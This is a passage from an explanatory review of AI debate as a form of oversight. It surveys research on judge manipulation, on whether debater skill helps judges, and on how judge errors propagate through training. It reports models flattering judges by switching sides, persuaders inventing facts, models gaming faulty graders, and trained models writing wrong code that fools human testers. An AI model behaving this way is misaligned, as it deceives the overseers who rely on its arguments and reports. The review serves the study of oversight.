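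Of the people who read the plain debates, to which no trick had been added, 49% reported noticing bias, so a liar who accused an honest opponent of manipulation would find many judges ready to agree. Judges who said they knew the relevant bias well followed the trick as often as anyone else, and those who gave their confidence one of the two highest ratings were right less than half the time.

A general warning may not be enough. *Just the Facts* found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by about 9 points. But that AI relied mainly on evidence, and there is no reason for a warning to make good evidence less convincing, so a warning might work better against jargon.

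An opponent may do better by leading the judge back to the evidence than by complaining about style. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 people who explained their verdict by physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons, many of whom had focused on the colonel's pockets. But in a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all four stories, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulative debater about as often as other judges did. Attention to evidence seems to help when one clue is decisive, but these results don't show that it protects a judge from manipulation.

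A fairly simple experiment is still missing. Researchers could take the same debates and test three replies: one that ignores a trick, one that exposes it, and one that falsely accuses a plain argument of manipulation. The results would support Irving and colleagues' expectation if exposing tricks restored accuracy and false accusations failed.

### Appeals to emotion

Liu and colleagues did not test emotional appeals. Most evidence on such appeals comes from persuasion experiments, in which one AI system tries to convince one person. The person can usually answer back, but no second AI argues the other side, so these experiments resemble consultancy more than debate.

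Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, used single written arguments with no opposing speaker. They had language models add emotion to short arguments that contained a known fallacy, without repairing the logic. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them as pets, and the emotional version added a description of ferrets playing happily around the room. Readers then tried to identify the fallacy in the original or emotional version.

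When emotion was added, readers' scores for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%, and their accuracy at noticing a fallacy fell by 5.5%. Both figures are relative, so a score of 60 for naming the type would fall to about 51. But readers rated the emotional arguments only slightly more convincing. This suggests that emotion in a debate may do more to hide a flaw than to win the judge over directly. A judge who is poor at spotting fallacies needs the opponent to name them, and the readers in Chen and colleagues' study had no opponent to do this.

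Emotion can also be an appropriate part of an argument. Chen and colleagues point out that fear is justified when the house is burning, and a debater who makes the judge feel the seriousness of a real danger is not cheating. In their data, readers who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment found arguments more convincing, but this was only a correlation. Readers often did not feel the emotion the model was supposed to produce, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a skilled debater could achieve by appealing to emotion.

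AI judges respond differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how people and models reacted to single replies that challenged an opinion. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24% on average. An experiment with an AI judge could therefore understate the danger of emotional appeals to people. The models also gave more weight than people did to signs of the speaker's credibility, so debaters trained against an AI judge might learn to sound authoritative instead of appealing to emotion.

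### Why facts persuade, and why some of them are false

The largest experiments suggest that information changes opinions more than emotion does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. No one argued the other side, although participants could object. Each model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Some instructions called for methods from political psychology, such as telling stories or presenting a policy in terms of the listener's moral values.

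The instruction to give facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, a method based on a sympathetic exchange of personal experience, did worse than the simple instruction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used the same fact-heavy approach against human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, and the AI was more persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, the only change that clearly made the AI less persuasive was forbidding it to use evidence and reasoned counterargument.

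This is only partly encouraging for debate, because a judge who responds to factual claims may favour the side with the facts but can also be persuaded by false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Training open-source models to choose the replies most likely to persuade also reduced accuracy, though only by 2.2 points, while increasing persuasion by 2.3 points.

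They also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. In a debate, the opponent might not have time to answer them all, which is the problem Kovařík and Carey described.

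The false claims may not have persuaded people. One model, told explicitly to make things up, became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. Across all the conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims added no detectable persuasive power once they accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of trying to say as much as possible. If so, a rule that limits the number of claims, or penalizes false ones, could reduce falsehoods without giving liars the advantage.

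It is less clear whether truth itself helps. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models argued either for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could lie, and no second AI argued the other side during the conversation. The models shifted people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than did those who heard the case against it.

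A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, which supports the hope that an honest reply can repair the damage. The correction was the closest the experiment came to having an opponent, but the misleading AI had no chance to answer it, whereas a dishonest debater would. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, so the ability to lie was important here, even though fabrication added nothing on political issues. One possible reason for the difference is that a political policy usually has some true arguments in its favour, while a false conspiracy theory has few.

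*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, with AI persuaders succeeding 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood. The truth's advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were initially 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. People who are sure and right presumably know something that helps them resist a false argument. Debate judges often know very little, and the truth had the smallest advantage among people who were unsure. These figures are tentative because the planned analyses found only limited evidence of any advantage.

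### Arguments written for one reader

A debater with information about the judge could choose the arguments most likely to persuade that person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving the model information about the participant added 0.43 percentage points to its persuasive effect on average, and never more than 1. Some of these models were given the participant's age, gender and politics as well as their reasons for holding an opinion.

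Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, report a result that looks much more alarming. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, so the people being persuaded were also arguing the other side. Some opponents received basic personal details about the participant. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Because the comparison is with human opponents, it doesn't separate the effect of tailoring from everything else GPT-4 does better than a human debater. The result does show that arguing back is not enough to protect someone from persuasion, at least if they are an amateur debater.

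*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on tailoring as conflicting and cites a 2024 experiment in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The large experiment deserves more weight on policy opinions, but its small average effect could hide a larger one on some people. Training a debater against the same judge thousands of times would also give it much more information about that judge than any of these models had about their readers.

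### Group loyalty

Loyalty to a party or a nation weakened persuasion but did not block it. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump on a 100-point scale after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. No second chatbot argued for the other candidate. Few people changed how they planned to vote. PsyPost reports similar results from elections in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots were less than half as persuasive when they could not use facts and evidence.

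Loyalty can also affect how a judge sees the speaker. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people argued with an AI presented as coming from their own country or a foreign one, and the participant was again the AI's only opponent. Participants said they trusted the foreign AI less, but it changed their views just as much, and their way of arguing did not differ between the two. They conceded more slowly on topics tied to their identity. Distrust of a speaker might matter more in a debate, because the judge has a rival speaker to believe instead.

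None of these experiments separately tested arguments that invite the judge to side with their own group, such as a hint that only outsiders would believe the honest answer. Judges can also side with someone like themselves without being prompted. In one of Liu and colleagues' stories, the debaters disagreed about which of two hotel porters was a thief. One judge, who admitted to identifying with the quieter porter as a fellow reserved person, blamed the other porter, but the quieter one was guilty.

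Appeals to emotion and identity may also be better at changing what people do than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked people to sign real petitions, and no one argued against signing. Among eight strategies, giving information about the issue was one of the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the other strategies, which included stirring up emotion and telling people they were the kind of person who acts. Combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

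A verdict in a debate is more like an opinion than a signature, because the judge risks nothing and commits to nothing by giving it. The results on opinions are probably the better guide, then. But the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, and a judge who already leans one way must also turn that leaning into a decision. If appeals to emotion and identity help with that step, opinion surveys would not detect the effect, but training on verdicts would still reward debaters for making those appeals.

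## Whether better debaters lead judges nearer the truth

In the log-odds model, more skilled debaters help the honest side only if their skill increases the weight of truth more than the weight of unanswered rhetoric. Researchers can test this without retraining any model by having debaters of different ability argue before the same judge and comparing the verdicts with known answers.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

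Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. They were more accurate when they could see the selected passages, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

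The debaters in that experiment did not respond to each other's arguments, although debate is supposed to work through that exchange. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Sixteen judges had five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. When they had little incentive to abstain, they answered correctly 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds and 74.8% of the time with only the story and the passages. This small difference could be due to chance. In both experiments the judges could also search the story themselves, which left less for the debaters to contribute.

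In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let only the debaters read the story. This set-up, in which debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot, is called information asymmetry. It lets researchers simulate an expert and a layperson even if the two people are equally clever. The participants were 19 people from New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software had matched to the story. The judge chose when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round.

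Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Accuracy with humans, the stronger arguers, was therefore six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy. Advocates of debate hope for this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant.

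Judges did well with GPT-4 as a consultant largely because it was a poor liar. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because clumsy lies gave it away, while honest arguments never gave judges such a clear signal. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues also reviewed the roughly two dozen human debates that judges got wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake that a better debater would make less often. In the consultancies that judges got wrong, the most common problem was that a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence, which a better consultant would do more often. This is a plausible reason why skill would help in debate and hurt in consultancy. As a forecast, though, it is one-sided, because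 it is hard to tell from a transcript what better lie a more skilled dishonest debater might have told.

The same review found that the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge held in 29% of the lost debates, and that rhetoric or style swayed the judge in 8%, or about two debates. These judges were experienced debaters who knew the tricks, so ordinary raters would probably be swayed by style more often.

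### Selecting the more persuasive argument

Comparing students with GPT-4 gives only two levels of skill. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created many more with a method called best-of-N. A model writes N versions of an argument, and a second model, which cannot see the story, picks the version most likely to convince the judge. In some cases another model also criticised the draft, and the debater revised it. Using four language models and different amounts of selection, the researchers produced 20 debaters of varying ability and ranked them in a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

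All the debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When a model debated a copy of itself, the judge was also more accurate if the model had a higher rating. Selection, however, made consultants better at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

| Who argued | Who judged | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
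|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% and 48% in the table are the scores of judges who saw only the question and the two answers. The 28-point gains over those scores therefore measure the effect of hearing a debate at all, not of having better debaters. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so a large gap remains even after a good debate.

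The evidence linking debaters' skill to judges' accuracy is strong for AI judges, since the link held when the judge was a different model from the one that had selected the arguments. The evidence is much weaker for people. The human judges who reached 88% accuracy read debates between the most persuasive debaters, and Khan and colleagues did not show people a comparable range of weaker ones. They had also trained and screened these judges, keeping 21 of 30.

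### Why quotations help the honest side

In both hidden-story experiments, software compared each quotation with the text and marked the ones that matched. A debater could still choose a misleading passage but could not get an invented one marked as genuine. To test how much the quotations mattered, Khan and colleagues ran debates with arguments alone, with quotations alone, and with both. Judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. Letting both sides explain the evidence in their own words therefore helped the liar more than the honest debater.

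Genuine quotations help a judge who has never seen the original, because a liar must then find support in what the author wrote instead of making up a story in which the wrong answer is right. Without quotations, the judge could not tell that story from the true one. Suppose twelve passages bear on a question, nine supporting the true answer and three that a debater could twist to support the false one. If each side quotes three passages per round, they look evenly matched after the first round. In the second, the honest debater still has six passages to quote, while the liar has none left.

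The example also suggests why stopping early is a mistake. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human judges had stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong. Longer debates did not help the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' tests, however. GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate after one or two rounds as after six, and GPT-3.5 became less accurate after the second round.

Quotations alone are not enough. Judges did worse with human consultants than with human debaters, even though the consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round, because a consultant can leave out the passage that settles the question. The judge needs an opponent who has read the same story and wants to find that passage.

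Quotation may also explain part of the link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations, while weaker ones made up quotations more often. So a high rating partly reflected skill at finding evidence, which is more useful to the side with more evidence. A tournament without quotations might have rewarded a different skill and produced a different trend.

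Letting a judge check claims can backfire if the judge can do only a little checking. The forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes debates between two copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B about three invented continents. The judge had not read the descriptions of the continents, but could ask another model whether the text supported a particular claim. Each percentage below is the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

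| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

When checking spoiled the larger judge's verdict, the checking model had usually answered that a true claim was false. In one case, the text reported that a penalty had been paid but did not mention whether anyone disputed it, and the checking model answered "no" when asked if it was paid without dispute. That is a fault in the checker, but the smaller judge's usual mistake is more worrying because people could easily make it too. It confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and concluded that this debater must be right. The experiment is small, with only 39 debates in the column for 20 checks, and its debaters are weak by current standards. But it shows that a verified fact helps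 the honest side only if the judge can also tell whether the fact matters.

### Debates with nothing hidden

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to simulate a gap in expertise, but a far more capable AI system would differ from its supervisor in how well it reasons as well as in what it has read. If the judge can already see all the evidence, the debaters can help only by making it easier to understand or check.

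Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images. In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

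Debate beat consultancy in every type of task. Judges answering alone were a harder baseline, but debate beat that too on the tasks with a hidden article, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest. Judges who read the article themselves did better still, so the debates conveyed only part of its information. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It reduced the accuracy of Gemma 7B, which was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself and so had no expert to learn from.

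In a separate tournament, Kenton and colleagues varied the debaters' skill, using four models and a fifth version that picked the best of four arguments. As in Khan and colleagues' tournament, every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. When nothing was hidden from the judge, accuracy barely changed, and the advantage of defending the right answer did not clearly grow with skill. Picking the best of four arguments made a debater more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate. This is a mildly bad sign for training, which also selects arguments for their success with the judge.

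Each side in these debates gave only one opening statement, so the debates could not show any benefit of rebuttal. The models may also have been better prepared to answer questions than to judge debates, since developers test and tune them mainly on questions.

The results for debate were more encouraging when the AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. In open consultancy, the judge accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent had to defend the other answer, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones.

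Average accuracy can hide this benefit. In an invented example, a model is right 84% of the time. A judge in consultancy accepts 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so the judge's verdict is correct 79% of the time. A judge in debate accepts 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and is correct 78% of the time. The two judges are almost equally accurate, but the debate judge rewards a quarter fewer of the model's mistakes.

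### A critic who knows more and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others when the judge can see everything. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's answer, and the judge decided whether that answer was right. They compared this setup with open consultancy, using 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid.

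They measured performance by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines what share of the answers in a group the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it puts an answer in that group. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right answers and for wrong answers. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

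A judge can reach the correct verdict without working through the problem, so the researchers also had a model review the judges' reasoning. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
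| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic classified answers better than a judge who saw only the answer, and the judge checked the criticism. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. Five pairs are also too few to confirm a general rule.

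The critic's advantage over the particular judge predicted the result better than general ability did. Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairs that did not benefit.

The gains came mainly from catching mistakes. In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected changed little. This makes sense because a critic can give the judge something definite to test, such as an input on which the program fails. Later rounds added little, since the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases when it saw only the critic's opening statement. The experiment is therefore better evidence for independent criticism than for the long exchange that the theory of debate relies on.

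Commenters in an online discussion of the results objected, among other things, that macro-F1 favours judges who approve and reject in balanced numbers. If half the answers are right, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more, so some of debate's advantage could come from the measure. The researchers replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which showed gains of 7.6 to 10.9 points for the three successful pairs, so the choice of measure explains only part of the benefit.

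A second objection was that this is hardly debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer and neither has to defend an answer it believes is wrong. The researchers accepted that their format is not adversarial. The experiment is therefore limited as evidence about debating skill. It shows that a better critic can help a judge, but it does not test that critic against an equally improved opponent defending a wrong answer.

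Another commenter pointed out that the debater and judge in each pair came from the same model family. Such models may interpret each other's output unusually well but may also share blind spots, so a critic from another family could be more or less useful.

The researchers' follow-up figures raise doubts about how independently the judges checked the answers. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's score for labelling answers correctly was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but the researchers suspected that the judge was often just following the critic. If so, a reviewer who finds a calculation in a transcript can't assume that the calculation determined the verdict.

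They also added mathematics problems, where the gpt-oss pair did do better with debate than with consultancy. But its macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution, without any arguments. Debate's advantage came from avoiding the harm done by consultancy's one-sided defence.

Debate can also mislead a judge when neither side is right. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported programming debates in which each of two models defended its own solution. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right only 11% of the time, compared with 62% when each model made its case without answering the other. Watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections seems to have convinced the judge that one of them must be correct. Greater skill at rebuttal could make this worse. Having only one proposed answer, and a critic free to reject it, avoids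 the problem.

### Arguing for one's own belief or for the judge's

A debater who can choose a side can also win by adopting the judge's existing opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using 145 subjective questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. To find out what each of four models believed, they asked each question five times and then reworded it, dropping any question on which rewording changed a model's answer.

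Next they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief and asked the model which side it would defend. For a model that put duty before retribution, for example, the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side that suited the judge. They rarely switched when the question came without a description of the judge, so they were probably adapting their choice to please the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where no opponent would challenge them, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

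In the debates, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. This would be good news if it also held for judges open to flattery, because flattery would then make a debater less persuasive. The experiment shows that models try to flatter a judge, but it leaves open whether flattery works. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not hold the opinions in the description, and Carro and colleagues had told it to be objective. A judge who fit the description might well have rewarded the flattery.

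A simpler explanation for the advantage of sincerity may be that the judge already agreed with the sincere debaters. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it, so it probably had opinions of its own. If those resembled the debaters' opinions, a model arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's belief too. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the debater believed, it generally rated those against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. If these better arguments lost more often, the judge may have been voting for positions instead of arguments.

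Without a ground truth, comparing debaters of different skill would not show whether the better ones lead judges to more accurate verdicts. The strongest debater, OpenAI's o3, won more than 70% of its debates against the other models, but nobody can say whether it brought the judge closer to the right answer.

### Where skill has favoured the truth

Better debaters have most clearly helped judges when the judge can't see a text, the debaters can prove what it contains, and one of them is arguing for the right answer. Some real disputes resemble this, such as whether a contract allows a payment or whether a log file shows a break-in. Forecasting and choosing a research project do not, because people can agree on what every document says and still disagree about what to conclude. When the judge can see everything the debaters can, more skilled debaters have helped if a critic could find mistakes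 the judge had missed and the judge could confirm them, for example by running a test that a program fails.

The evidence that debaters' skill itself helps human judges is thin. It rests mainly on the six-point difference between student debaters and GPT-4, which could be due to chance. The experiment on unfamiliar science by Carro and colleagues shows that people can learn from strong AI debaters without verified quotations, but it used only one debating model. A better test would have weak, middling and very strong pairs of debaters argue the same questions before human judges, with and without checkable evidence.

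Most of these experiments used debaters whose developers had trained them to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Better instructions and more plausible wrong answers reduced the problem, but this tendency to concede may still explain part of the measured advantage of debaters defending the right answer. Training that rewards a debater for winning with a wrong answer could remove the tendency.

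## How a judge's errors pass into the trained model

When debaters are trained on a judge's verdicts, a wrong verdict rewards the argument that produced it, and the model then makes more arguments like that one. Wrong verdicts had no such effect in most of the experiments so far, because nobody trained the debaters on them.

### From one verdict to a habit

With a common type of reinforcement learning algorithm, a round of training goes as follows:

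1. The model makes several attempts at the same question, say four.
2. The judge's verdict gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If two attempts earn 1 and two earn 0, the winners score +1 and the losers −1 after rescaling.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the winning attempts become slightly likelier and the losing ones slightly less likely.
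5. The next debates contain more of whatever won, and the judge rules on those.

Training makes every feature of a winning argument more likely, whether or not it helped the argument win. If a winning argument has a sound calculation, a confident tone and a wrong date, all three become more likely. Over thousands of debates, features that don't affect the judge appear about equally often in winning and losing arguments, so the changes in their likelihood mostly cancel out. Features that persuade the judge still become more likely, even if they have nothing to do with the truth.

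Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far this can go in an idealised form of RLHF, where training raises the reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × reward),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards reward. Suppose a model flatters the judge in 20% of its arguments, and flattery always adds 0.1 to the reward. With β at 10, the trained model flatters the judge 40% of the time. With β at 30, it does so 83% of the time. The judge's taste for flattery is equally mild in both cases, and only the amount of training pressure differs.

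In this formula, training amplifies a behaviour but cannot create it. This offers limited protection, because a language model has some small chance of producing almost anything. Flattery that began in 0.1% of arguments would reach about 2% at the higher setting, and further training could increase it from there.

### Two judges who are wrong equally often

Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of questions. In every debate, one side defends the true answer and the other a false one, and the winner receives a reward of 1.

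The erratic judge makes mistakes at random. The predictable judge picks the false answer whenever it comes with an exact statistic, and is otherwise always right. At first, 20% of the questions have a false answer with an exact statistic.

| | Erratic judge | Predictable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts at the start | 20% | 20% |
| Average reward over all questions, true answer against false | 0.8 against 0.2 | 0.8 against 0.2 |
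| Reward when the false answer has no statistic | 0.8 against 0.2 | 1 against 0 |
| Reward when the false answer has a statistic | 0.8 against 0.2 | 0 against 1 |
| Questions on which training favours the truth | 100% | 80% |
| The same, once debaters can invent a statistic for any false answer | 100% | 0% |

Average accuracy alone would not distinguish these judges. With the erratic judge, the true answer earns more on every question, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, random mistakes multiply the training signal by 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. Here that is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. The signal would disappear only if both rates reached 50%.

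With the predictable judge, training rewards falsehood on a fifth of the questions from the beginning. That share can grow if debaters can add the feature that misleads the judge to any argument. A prejudice against a suspect's home town affects only cases that involve someone from that town, because debaters can't change where the suspect comes from. But if the judge is swayed by statistics, a debater can make one up in any case. Once the model learns to do so, the false side can win every debate, and the judge's error rate rises from 20% to 100% even though the judge has not changed.

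The judge's errors affect training differently when there is no opponent. A judge who looks at one answer at a time would accept both a plain true answer and a false one with a statistic. Both would receive the same reward, so training would not favour the true answer, and the model could drift towards whichever is easier to produce.

### What happens when researchers plant the errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly, and then added errors to the grader. Without these errors, the models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct.

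Random grading errors slowed the models' learning but hardly affected their final performance. The same was true when the grader always rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

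Predictable false acceptances did lasting harm. When the grader accepted any answer close enough, the models soon got nearly everything accepted and stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", they learned to begin with that word and also stopped improving early, though most of their arithmetic was still right. When the word was "python", they learned to write what looked like code, followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

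Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two words to the behaviour that accompanies each. A model can say "Certainly" and still do the sum, but pretending to run a program replaces doing the sum. How often the behaviour appears before training also matters, since a model can't be rewarded for something it never does. The grader's initial error rate was a poor guide to how the models would turn out. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse.

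These results make predictable rejections look fairly harmless, but that conclusion does not carry over to debate. When a judge chooses between a true and a false answer, accepting the false one means rejecting the true one, so a wrong verdict rewards the lie and also penalises the honest argument against it.

Errors in training average out only if they vary between attempts at the same question, not just between questions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tests was 0.892 with 5% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, and still 0.869 with 30% of each. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that training failed completely when random answers replaced the correct ones in the answer key. The two results are compatible because a random entry in the key is wrong in the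 same way every time the model attempts that question, so the right answer never earns a reward.

### Models that learned to convince people

The grader in those experiments was a program with artificial faults. Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect with human evaluators. Their study has two parts, and the one about long stories is much less reliable because of faults that Chandna and colleagues found. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The model usually had too little of the story to determine the answer, so almost the only way it could increase its reward was to make its argument more plausible.

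The programming experiment is stronger evidence. In a pilot study, people checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward reproduces people's predictable failure to test difficult cases. After training, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests on it.

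After the model was trained, the share of its programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. The students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the increase.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that a student wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, which left students more dependent on testing. In one case, a student noticed that the earlier model's program was wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but didn't notice that the trained model's program was wrong, though it passed only 26.8%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the resulting model misled people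 far less often when it was wrong.

Chandna and colleagues also found a fault in the programming experiment: its software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Such a tight limit might encourage dense, unreadable code whatever the evaluators did. Chandna's team did not repeat this experiment, so how much the limit contributed is unknown. But the limit would not easily explain the most important result here, that wrong programs passed the students' tests.

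### Agreement as a learned habit

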